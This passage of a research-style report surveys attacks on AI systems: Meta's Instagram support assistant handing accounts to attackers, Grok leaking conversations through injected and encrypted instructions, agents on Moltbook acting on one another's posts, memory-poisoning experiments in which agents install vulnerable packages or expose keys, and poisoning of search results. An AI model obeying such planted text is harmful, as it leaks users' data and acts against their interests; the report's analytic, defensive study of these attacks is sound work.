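The recipient sold the tokens soon afterwards, according to the AI Incident Database. 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. Some reports described the remaining 20%, then worth about $30,000 to $40,000, as an informal reward for finding the flaw. Nobody could cancel the transfer once the network had recorded it, so recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation.

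### Meta's support assistant on Instagram

At the end of May 2026, intruders briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant with pro-Iranian images. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on June 1 that instructions for taking over accounts through Meta's AI support assistant had begun to circulate on Telegram. A video purportedly showed an attacker asking the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. In the video, the assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password.

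Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. Word also spread on Telegram on May 31. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Meta learned of the problem from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring.

The people behind the Telegram video said they had also used the method to take short account names, which they claimed could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. Thieves who plan to resell accounts have good reason to stay quiet, whereas defacing a famous account was bound to attract attention.

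Meta's filing lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, from this week in security, took this as the minimum number of people whose accounts attackers had compromised, while SecurityWeek described it as the number of accounts potentially affected. SecurityWeek's more cautious reading seems better, because a reset link that reached the wrong person did not necessarily lead to a takeover. An attacker who got in could read private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

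Most press reports described a chatbot that hackers had tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared the chatbot to a human support worker whom a caller talks into handing over an account. He told Krebs on Security that AI bots are just as eager to help and as easy to persuade.

Meta gave a different explanation in its notification letter. It wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. When someone requested a password reset, the system failed to properly check the email address they supplied against the one on file, and it sent the reset link to an address that had no connection with the account.

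The two explanations differ on whether the attack would also have worked on an ordinary web form with boxes for the account name and email address. If Meta is right, the form would have sent the link to the attacker too, because the check was missing from a step after the conversation. If the press description is right, the form would have refused, and the attackers succeeded because they used the conversation to get the model to do something ordinary software would not have done.

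The public evidence favours Meta's version, though not decisively. SecurityWeek describes the hackers as getting in simply by asking. The published screenshots show plain requests with no apparent attempt to override the assistant's instructions, as one would expect if nothing was checking the address. But the same requests could also have worked if the model was supposed to verify ownership and failed to. Only Meta has the system prompt and tool-call records that could show which happened.

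Meta also had an interest in defending its AI product, although its explanation reflects poorly on the company. It connected an assistant for locked-out users to a function that could give away their accounts, and the check that should have made this safe did not work. Even if the conversational part was sound, the system as a whole could still give an account to the wrong person.

The attack reportedly failed on every account that had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that a check outside the conversation could stop the attack even if the assistant complied.

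If Meta's account is correct, this was probably not prompt injection. The attacker typed a false claim of ownership, and the model passed on a request of the kind Meta had built it to handle, so no text diverted it from its task. If Meta had told the model to verify ownership and the attacker's text overrode that instruction, the case would be direct injection, by the test used earlier to separate injection from jailbreaks. Either way, the system was a confused deputy, because it used its power to reset passwords on behalf of people who had no right to the accounts.

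Counting the 20,225 affected accounts as prompt injection cases would make language models look easier to manipulate than this incident can show. It would also lead engineers to the wrong fix, since training a model to resist manipulation does not add the missing comparison between two email addresses.

Meta removed the code path that had allowed the resets and disabled the assistant, which The Decoder identified as a recovery tool named High Touch Support. It also invalidated the reset links, made affected users choose new passwords, and said it was checking its other chatbots for similar problems.

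### Data leaks from Grok

The leaks from Grok are a clearer example of Willison's three ingredients. In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that Grok followed instructions placed in other users' posts, in images and in PDFs. At the time xAI was also adding the user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt. This helps an assistant personalise its answers, but also lets an attacker write an instruction that takes effect only for a particular person or country.

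Rehberger demonstrated this with a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden text naming one user. When that user asked Grok for a summary, it gave Einstein's birthplace as Seattle and added that Einstein had said the Earth was flat. For another user, it correctly gave his birthplace as Ulm, in Germany. Anyone who checked the document from a different account would have seen nothing wrong, which makes such an attack hard to confirm after a complaint.

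The more serious finding was that injected text could make Grok send parts of a user's conversation to an attacker's server. X's iPhone app loaded images from outside servers when Grok included them in an answer, and the request for an image could carry text from the conversation. The server also received the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection. Grok's web version did not have this flaw.

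Rehberger reported his findings to xAI, which at first said it could not reproduce the leak. A few weeks later his original demonstration stopped working. Rehberger could not tell whether xAI had tried to fix the problem or had changed the app for another reason. He found a way around the change, and three volunteers confirmed on the first try that their data leaked. After several weeks of questions, xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label for findings that a company does not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. It maintained that the leak had no practical impact.

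xAI's view had some merit. The victim had to show Grok a hostile post, image or document, and Grok had access to far less than an assistant connected to a mailbox. Rehberger also failed to make an injection start Grok's image generator, so injected text did not give an attacker every function. But people tell chatbots private things, and an attacker could have used a single popular image to collect data from everyone who asked Grok about it. Rehberger warned that the same flaws would become more severe as xAI added features. Willison (2024) wrote in a note also titled *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that the company did not seem to be taking the problem seriously.

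A day or two after Rehberger published, xAI removed the conversation and the username from the first image request, but the app still loaded images from outside servers. Rehberger thought that data might still leak later in a conversation. When xAI released a separate Grok app for iPhones in January 2025, he found the same weakness there. Most companies on Willison's list had blocked this route for leaking data, whereas xAI had restricted some of the data that could be sent through it.

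*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes another way to steal private data. In the company's test, a user asked Grok's web chat to summarize an ordinary-looking page that contained encrypted instructions. Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them, opening an address on a server that stood in for the attacker's. The address included the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed in the conversation. Grok showed no warning and did not ask for confirmation.

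The encryption mattered because safety filters usually scan text without running code, so a filter checking the page would have found only scrambled characters. Grok could run code, and doing so decrypted the instructions. Adversa also thinks Grok trusted the decrypted instructions more because they appeared as output from its own software rather than as part of a stranger's page. This is plausible, but Adversa published no comparison with the same instructions in plain text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

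"Zero-click" means the user did not have to click a malicious link in the answer, though they still had to ask Grok about the attacker's page. That is a small obstacle on a platform where people share links all day. Neither Adversa nor Rehberger described a theft from an unsuspecting user, and Adversa gave no success rate for Grok. Adversa sells protection against such attacks, but it withheld the working text and gave xAI more than two months' notice before publishing.

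Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, 2026. The company acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and it did not respond to further messages sent on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. The next day, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking the data. As of early December, neither xAI nor the researchers appear to have announced a fix.

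The route Adversa used to extract data is harder to close than the one in the iPhone app. An app can stop loading images from unknown servers without losing much, but an assistant that cannot open web pages cannot summarise them. The software around the model has to distinguish an address the user wants opened from one that the model has filled with the user's data. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026) reports that Adversa traced the problem to this software, which let text from an outside page direct the browsing tool and put private data into its requests. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would also prevent the leak, but nobody knows how to build one.

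The potential damage grows as xAI connects Grok to more of its users' accounts. In *Three Israeli Studies, a String of Failures*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet, Kahan (2026) described a separate flaw in Grok Bot that could let an attacker take over the agent's server and reach the user's connected email and calendar. Kahan wrote that the flaw was still open more than 75 days after researchers reported it.

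## Agents that read one another's posts

In the Bankrbot theft, one model treated another model's public reply as a payment instruction. Agents routinely read one another's posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. They also comment and vote, and many can use files, accounts and other tools on their owners' behalf. The site resembles Reddit, with topic boards called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch.

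Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it had bought Moltbook (Republic World, *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook*, 2026). The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, and Meta did not disclose the price (The Next Web, *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*). As of early December, no reports had appeared of a later sale or closure. Most of the security research dates from Moltbook's first weeks, and the network has grown a great deal since. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026, revised in October) includes a dataset of more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

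### Reading on a timer

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, software for an always-on assistant that anyone can configure and extend. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how such an agent takes part. The agent installs the Moltbook skill, a package of instructions that extends what it can do. The skill recommends setting up a "heartbeat", a check-in every 30 minutes. At each heartbeat, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook, follows the instructions in it and requests recent posts. Its model then decides whether to vote, comment, open a link or write a post.

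In the notation used earlier, suppose one agent publishes an output Y₁. A second agent's model may then receive

S₂ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ (C₂ ⊕ Y₁)

and its own output Y₂ may enter a third agent's context. If Y₁ contains hostile text, this is indirect injection. But U₂ is now a standing instruction to visit the site, and nobody is waiting for an answer, so a strange result may go unnoticed. The request is also vague. An instruction in a post is clearly out of place when a user has only asked about a ferry time. An agent on Moltbook is there to take part, and upvoting a post that asks for upvotes may be what its owner wanted. Any tool call the model makes uses the owner's permissions.

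The site was also insecure at first. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read from and write to the site's database, which held access keys for 1.5 million agents, according to Fortune (2026). Wiz's researchers confirmed that they could change live posts, so an attacker could have added text to posts that agents were already reading.

Many of the posts came from people, directly or indirectly. An owner can tell an agent to publish exact wording, and a script can post through the same interface. Li (2026) used timing to estimate how common this was. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat leaves fairly regular gaps between posts, while a person's interventions are irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their mean, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. In fourteen days of data, 15.3% of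 active agents were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The method would miss a person who posts on a schedule. Still, the results suggest that people used agents to send many of the attacks on Moltbook.

### Attacks in the first nine days

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed an archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, covering January 28 to February 5. They searched it for patterns associated with seven kinds of attack and flagged 15,915 instances. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% were social engineering and 3.7% were prompt injection. They concluded that the most effective attacks on the platform were social rather than technical.

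That conclusion depends heavily on the labels. The *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) from Simula, the Norwegian institute that built the archive, uses a similar term, API command injection, for commands that someone puts in a post or comment hoping that agents will run them. Under the broad definition of prompt injection given earlier, such a command is an attempt at injection, and so is an essay meant to persuade agents to drop their safety rules, which Zhang and colleagues count as social engineering. Their 3.7% covers only what matched the patterns under one heading.

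The patterns were also unreliable. The team's example of a prompt injection is actually a bug report about Moltbook's voting system, though it included code to exploit the flaw, which could do harm if an agent ran it. A separate scan of the same archive for leaks and manipulation found 5,105 matches for attempts to manipulate agents, including stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, whereas the 3.7% amounts to only about 590 instances.

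Keyword detection wrongly flags posts that quote an attack to warn others, and such posts were probably common on a network where 13.6% of posts touched on security and attacks. It also misses attacks that use new wording. The research project Failure First reported that Moltbook's most popular post matched seven classes of attack when a model judged its meaning, but none when it was checked by keyword. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overcount or undercount.

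Attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 of normal posts, and received twice as many comments. The team took this as evidence that the ranking system amplifies attacks. But four posts, all social engineering, raised the mean considerably. Their scores ranged from 585,886 to 730,718 and totaled nearly 2.8 million. Even if all 15,915 flagged instances were separate posts, their total score would be about 4.9 million, so these four would account for more than half of it. The four scores are also hard to believe, since the archive contains only 27,269 agents and the voting system had a known flaw. Attack posts may well have been popular, but the sixfold difference is weak evidence of how popular they were.

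The team also classified the responses to attack posts. Of these, 7.5% were defensive, meaning they warned others or reported the post, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical question. These figures are based on what agents wrote, so they may include agents that posted an agreeable comment but did nothing else, and miss agents that followed a harmful instruction without commenting.

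### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how much of Moltbook was hostile range from a fraction of a percent to nearly a fifth, mostly because they count different things. In Simula's report, Riegler and Gautam found 506 prompt injections in 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, or 2.6%. They counted posts with embedded instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them. Many of these only asked for upvotes or followers.

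10a Labs reported in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that 18.28% of 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days were harmful. The lab used a language model to categorize the posts, and people checked a sample of about 400. Most of the harmful posts were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. The checkers disagreed with the model's labels most often in this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too much. Prompt injections belong to the much smaller "malicious" category, along with scams and attempts to steal passwords or keys.

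A third estimate, from the student project *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), is based on keywords and includes embedded advertising.

| Estimate | Material | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, prompt injection only | 483,065 posts and comments | Matches under one of seven attack headings | About 0.1% |
| 10a Labs, malicious only | 228,684 posts | Scams, theft of credentials, dangerous commands, prompt injections | 1.48% |
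| Simula | 19,802 posts | Embedded instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Attempts to replace an agent's identity, commands, persuasion, advertising | 10.07% |
| 10a Labs, all harmful | 228,684 posts | The malicious posts, plus insults and manipulative rhetoric | 18.28% |

The 2.6% and 1.48% figures measure the most similar things, and they are fairly close. A few percent of posts is a more reasonable estimate than a fifth for how often an agent would encounter an instruction aimed at it.

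The dates also matter because a few accounts produced much of the hostile material. On January 31, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns, about 5,000 of them in a single minute. That equals 17% of the harmful posts in the 10a Labs count. One of these accounts also wrote 60 of Simula's 506 injections. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the worst offenders had been told to behave this way and had not come up with it themselves.

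In Keane's first sample, a single account wrote 27% of the injections. Keane reports an injection rate of 18.85% for that sample and 10.07% later, and attributes the fall to this account's smaller share. But the first sample's counts, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, give a rate of 8.8%, so the rate may not have fallen.

None of these studies measured how many agents obeyed. 10a Labs states that it documented exposure and did not try to measure compromise.

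### A harmless link

Zenity Labs came closer to measuring whether agents obey posts by running its own influence campaign. Its researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a link to a website the researchers controlled. The site only recorded visits. In less than a week, it logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

Reaching agents was harder than persuading them. The list of popular posts barely changed, and some posts stayed near the top for more than 17 days. Spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes. To get around this, the team used several accounts, published many variations and upvoted its own posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team.

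To find out which posts worked, the researchers also ran agents in a laboratory. They gave the agents a copy of Moltbook's feed with one post replaced by their own, and watched whether the agents ignored it, voted on it, commented or opened its link. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. They mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts that told a story and invited a reply worked much better, as did posts about subjects in the agents' instructions.

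This fits the models' training to disregard instructions in fetched material. An explicit order from a stranger is a recognisable warning sign, while an interesting post with a relevant link looks like the material an agent came to read. Zenity Labs gave no success rates for the laboratory test, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The live result also has limits. Several agents can share one internet address, and one agent can use several, so addresses do not match agents one to one. Opening a link on a social network is also not necessarily a mistake. The agent may have done an ordinary thing that happened to suit someone else, as with the scam links that Grok repeated. But a visit exposes the agent to a whole page of the attacker's text, and the request itself can carry private data, as in the Grok leaks. The campaign showed that a stranger could get many agents to open a link, but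 it did not test whether they would then do something harmful.

Evidence from other attempts is more limited. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes a researcher's time undercover on the site, where spam and scams were common. The researcher's own injections "had minimal impact", according to a passage that Slashdot quoted. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs could not confirm that anyone lost money.

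### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection on X usually affects one answer, but an agent with memory can carry the injected text into later sessions. OpenClaw keeps notes in ordinary text files and reloads them whenever it starts. In this report's notation, *ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on protecting these files, describes the start of a session as W ⊕ U, where W is the stored memory and U is the user's request. If a post leads the agent to change W, that change can influence every later session.

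Researchers call this memory poisoning. Unlike training-data poisoning, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the bad note is enough to undo it. But the note can be hard to find, because the original post may be gone and the note may look like something the user once said.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divided such an attack into three steps. The assistant has to store a false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The chance of success is therefore

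P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

The researchers tested the first step with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to send files. The researchers used an automated search to find an attack text that worked across many documents. They then tested the later steps in new conversations that did not include the document.

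The table gives the results when the model managed its own memory. The "used" columns cover later tasks related to the false memory.

| Model | Stored, behaviour | Stored, actions | Used, behaviour | Used, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
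| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

When the later task was related to the false memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated tasks. Across all three steps, related attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests for behaviour and 3.0% to 66.0% of tests for actions, depending on the model. Unrelated attacks almost never succeeded. A false preference for a brand of drink might therefore have no effect for months, until the user asks for help with shopping.

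The surrounding software also mattered. When a separate program decided what to remember, the storage rate for behaviour fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tried some attacks on the companies' public websites, and ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the 96% rate does not show how often attacks would succeed in general.

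Warnings in the system prompt helped unevenly. One carefully tuned set reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored behaviour memories to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised it back to 64.6%. The same warnings kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at zero.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put hostile text directly into the memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then gave the agents routine tasks. The text told the agents to expose a private key, install a software package with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. In single sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key. But Opus installed the package in 9 of 10 trials and GPT-5.5 in 8 of 10, and GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time.

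A refusal did not necessarily remove the danger. In tests with several sessions, Opus always refused to expose the key but left the instruction in the file every time. It usually identified the credit card rule as an injection and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is sensible when the files belong to the user, but a weaker model that later opened the same file would read the rule again. GPT-5.2 never installed the package when that was the only attack, but it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because its earlier code made the practice look normal.

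Each case had ten trials, so these percentages are rough. A model with a true failure rate of 26% would pass all ten trials about one time in twenty. Haiku's rate in an identical first session was 80% in one experiment and 60% in another.

The two papers seem to disagree about how easily outside text gets into memory. Pulipaka's team found it easy for most models, while Gadgil's team wrote that its early attempts did not readily succeed. Gadgil's agents stored instructions in files that they appeared to treat as privileged, whereas Pulipaka's assistants had a memory meant for facts about the user. Pulipaka's team also searched systematically for text that worked, while Gadgil's made only exploratory attempts. An agent that resists casual attempts may therefore still be vulnerable to a determined attacker.

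Neither team tested Moltbook. 10a Labs found posts there written to get agents to add outside instructions to their own configuration files, but nobody has published a count of the agents that did so.

### From copied posts to worms

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its author. The equivalent on Moltbook would be a post that led each agent to publish it again, so that other agents read it and did the same. Suppose that *n* agents read a post and that each has a probability *q* of publishing a copy that still works. The average number of new copies from each post is

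R = n × q

If R is below 1, the chain tends to die out. At R = 0.5, one post leads on average to one further copy in total. If R stays at 2, the tenth round alone produces about a thousand copies.

Parts of this process have happened. Zenity Labs got agents to act on a post and saw other agents publish variations of the post's text. But it did not report whether those copies included the link or whether anyone acted on them, and it could not rule out that people had told their agents to copy the posts. Repetition alone is poor evidence of spread, because one operator can control many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names and attribute the repetition to coordination.

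The conversations in their archive also suggest that chains were short. More than half of the posts received no comments, and only 0.09% of comments were two or more levels deep in a thread. These figures are not conclusive, because an agent can pass text on in a new post instead of a reply.

Self-spreading attacks remain a prediction. Zenity Labs warned that an attacker could use the same mechanism to spread worms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* predicts that an operator could hijack agents, use them to plant a story, and coordinate swarms to make it look popular. That would be dangerous even without a worm, because the operator could do the copying. The documented infections around Moltbook were more conventional. Fourteen fake skills on ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw users share skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers, according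 to Fortune (2026). One relied on people pasting a command into their own machines.

To demonstrate a worm, researchers would need to trace a post that made one agent publish a working copy, and show that the copy made a second agent do the same. No study of Moltbook has reported such a chain. Memory could raise *q* and make such a chain more likely, because an agent that has stored the instruction gets another chance to publish it at every heartbeat.

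## False material planted where assistants search

In Zenity Labs' tests, stories worked better on agents than orders did. An outsider can likewise change an assistant's answer without instructing it, by putting a false claim where the assistant will search, such as a post with the wrong departure time for a ferry.

Researchers often call this retrieval poisoning, although it doesn't change the model's weights. As in indirect injection, the attacker's text is in C, the fetched material, but it supplies false information instead of a command, so the model does what the user asked but gives a wrong answer.

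### From the question to the answer

Assistants that search the web work in roughly four steps, according to Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Software rewrites the user's question into search queries. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them. The software selects some of those pages for the model's context, and the model writes a summary, usually with links. A planted claim has to get through every step, so its chance of reaching the user is

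P(found) × P(selected, if found) × P(repeated, if selected)

The wording of a question strongly affects whether the search finds the claim. "When does the last ferry leave?" should bring up the ferry company's timetable, while "Why does the last ferry now leave at six?" is more likely to bring up the false post because it contains the claim. Planted material therefore works best on people who have already heard the story and want to know more.

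Ranking favours some sites over others. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten assistants in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations, depending on the assistant. Reddit was the most-cited site for both Google's AI search and Grok. The team also found that articles on sites an assistant often cited appeared in its answers sooner than matching articles elsewhere, which gives a false post on one of those sites an advantage. Forty posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves received no citations within a week.

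Many of the sites that assistants favour are open to newcomers. Of 22 publishing platforms the team tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Reddit was among the harder platforms to post on, because many of its communities require a record of well-received posts and their moderators delete many submissions.

The number of pages an assistant selects also varies. Grok cited 52 links per question on average, while Alibaba's Qwen cited between six and seven. A longer list gives a planted page more chances to be included, but each page probably has less influence on the answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, estimated that AI had written about 16% of the sources the engines cited on politics, health and the environment. It also suggested that the engines put the number and range of sources ahead of their quality. AI-written pages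 are easy to produce in bulk, though they are not necessarily false.

Research agents, which gather many pages to write a long report, also draw on users' posts. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs retrieved by three such systems were on sites where users write the content. More than half of those URLs were on Reddit.

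In the last step, the model may repeat the claim, qualify it, contradict it or leave it out. Liu and colleagues put distinctive made-up details, called markers, into their articles and looked for them in the answers. Once Grok began citing their articles on an invented concept, it cited them in 93.7% of its answers and repeated a marker in 53.3%. Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited the articles in 37.1% of its answers and never repeated a marker. A link to a bad source is therefore weak evidence that the source changed the answer.

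### Topics with few reliable sources

A model can compare a post that gives a false ferry time with other pages that give the right one, but not if the post is the only page on the subject. Researchers call such a gap a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes data voids as places where searches return few results from legitimate sources. The term comes from work on search engines, but the problem is worse with assistants, because people using a search engine see the links and may notice that they are poor.

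To test the effect of competing material, Liu and colleagues published an article on each of three topics on nine platforms, 27 in all, and queried the ten assistants for a week. The percentages in the table cover only assistants that cited the articles at least once, starting from the day each first did so.

| Topic of the planted articles | Assistants that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers with a marker |
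|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on an established subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited the articles and 7.5% contained a marker.

The product was also invented, but its markers rarely appeared in the answers, probably because the questions asked what to buy for a particular purpose and real products had their own pages. If so, a data void depends on the question as much as on the subject. Pages about an invented ferry company would dominate answers about that company, but would compete with pages about real ones when a traveller asked how to reach the island. The experiment used only one topic of each type, so it can't separate this effect from peculiarities of the three topics.

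The invented concept is an extreme case because nobody had written about it before. Almost as little has been written about some real subjects, such as breaking news, small companies, and rumours with details too obscure for anyone to have checked.

Some businesses sell placement in AI answers, often under the name generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within an hour one assistant had cited a post and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it doesn't show that a client could buy a better position in a crowded market.

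### Jokes and marketing on Reddit

In October 2024, users of Reddit's London forum who were tired of tourists overrunning their favourite restaurants began to praise Angus Steakhouse, a chain that Londoners like to mock. According to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI*, at least five more threads of rave reviews followed within days, and one commenter hoped that AI would learn from them and send tourists there.

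There is little sign that the joke succeeded as an attack on AI, although people often retell it that way. Kowatek's *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that searches for the best steak in London produced no AI answer, though a Reddit thread did reach the top of the ordinary results for the best steak sandwich. London Centric's *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse* concluded that the plan to influence AI recommendations "didn't even work", although press coverage of the joke gave the chain a lot of free publicity.

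Earlier in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza. Reporters traced the advice to an old Reddit comment, a joke that nobody had planned as a way to change AI answers. Few serious pages discuss glue as a pizza ingredient, so the joke had filled a data void. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compared such answers to a prank that made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure".

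In spring 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were flooding the forum so that AI search engines would pick up their posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Peptides seem a good target because many are sold in a grey market where users' own accounts may outnumber reliable studies. In a related article, Koebler quoted researchers who found that 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could make AI agents produce spam "pretty consistently".

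The moderators' report is good evidence of an attempt, since they see the posts and the accounts behind them, but it does not show how many chatbot answers changed. Measuring that would require asking chatbots the same questions before and after the posts appeared, as Liu and colleagues did with their own articles.

Reddit has an interest in stopping the practice, because its value to AI companies depends on its reputation for candid opinion. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) described how the company uses AI to find planted marketing. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported that Reddit's tools were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day, which matters because fake votes can raise a post's ranking. It also reported that the tools had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%, but that figure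 covers spam of every kind and measures only what users see, while an assistant can retrieve a post that hardly anyone has seen.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish and translate pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the sites published some 3.6 million articles that year.

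Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (March 2025) presents an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It used three styles of question for each story, which gave 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in all (Daly, *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots*). Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

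Many reports took the audit as confirmation that Russia was poisoning the training of Western AI. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) recounted that the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, had argued a month earlier that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI rather than reach human readers. The group called this "LLM grooming". At least one developer acted on the concern by removing the network's sites from its model's training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

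Sadeghi and Blachez, however, wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". An answer that links to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot found the article in a search, but not that the article changed the model's weights. The evidence of intent is also indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but he had good reason to want to impress them.

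In the main academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding rules, had chosen obscure prompts, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

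All 34 Pravda citations came from ten narrowly worded prompts, five of which the team had adapted from NewsGuard's. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a successful grooming campaign would have led to Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts, and that their results point to data voids instead. In an informal retest that UTS (2025), an Australian university, published in November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

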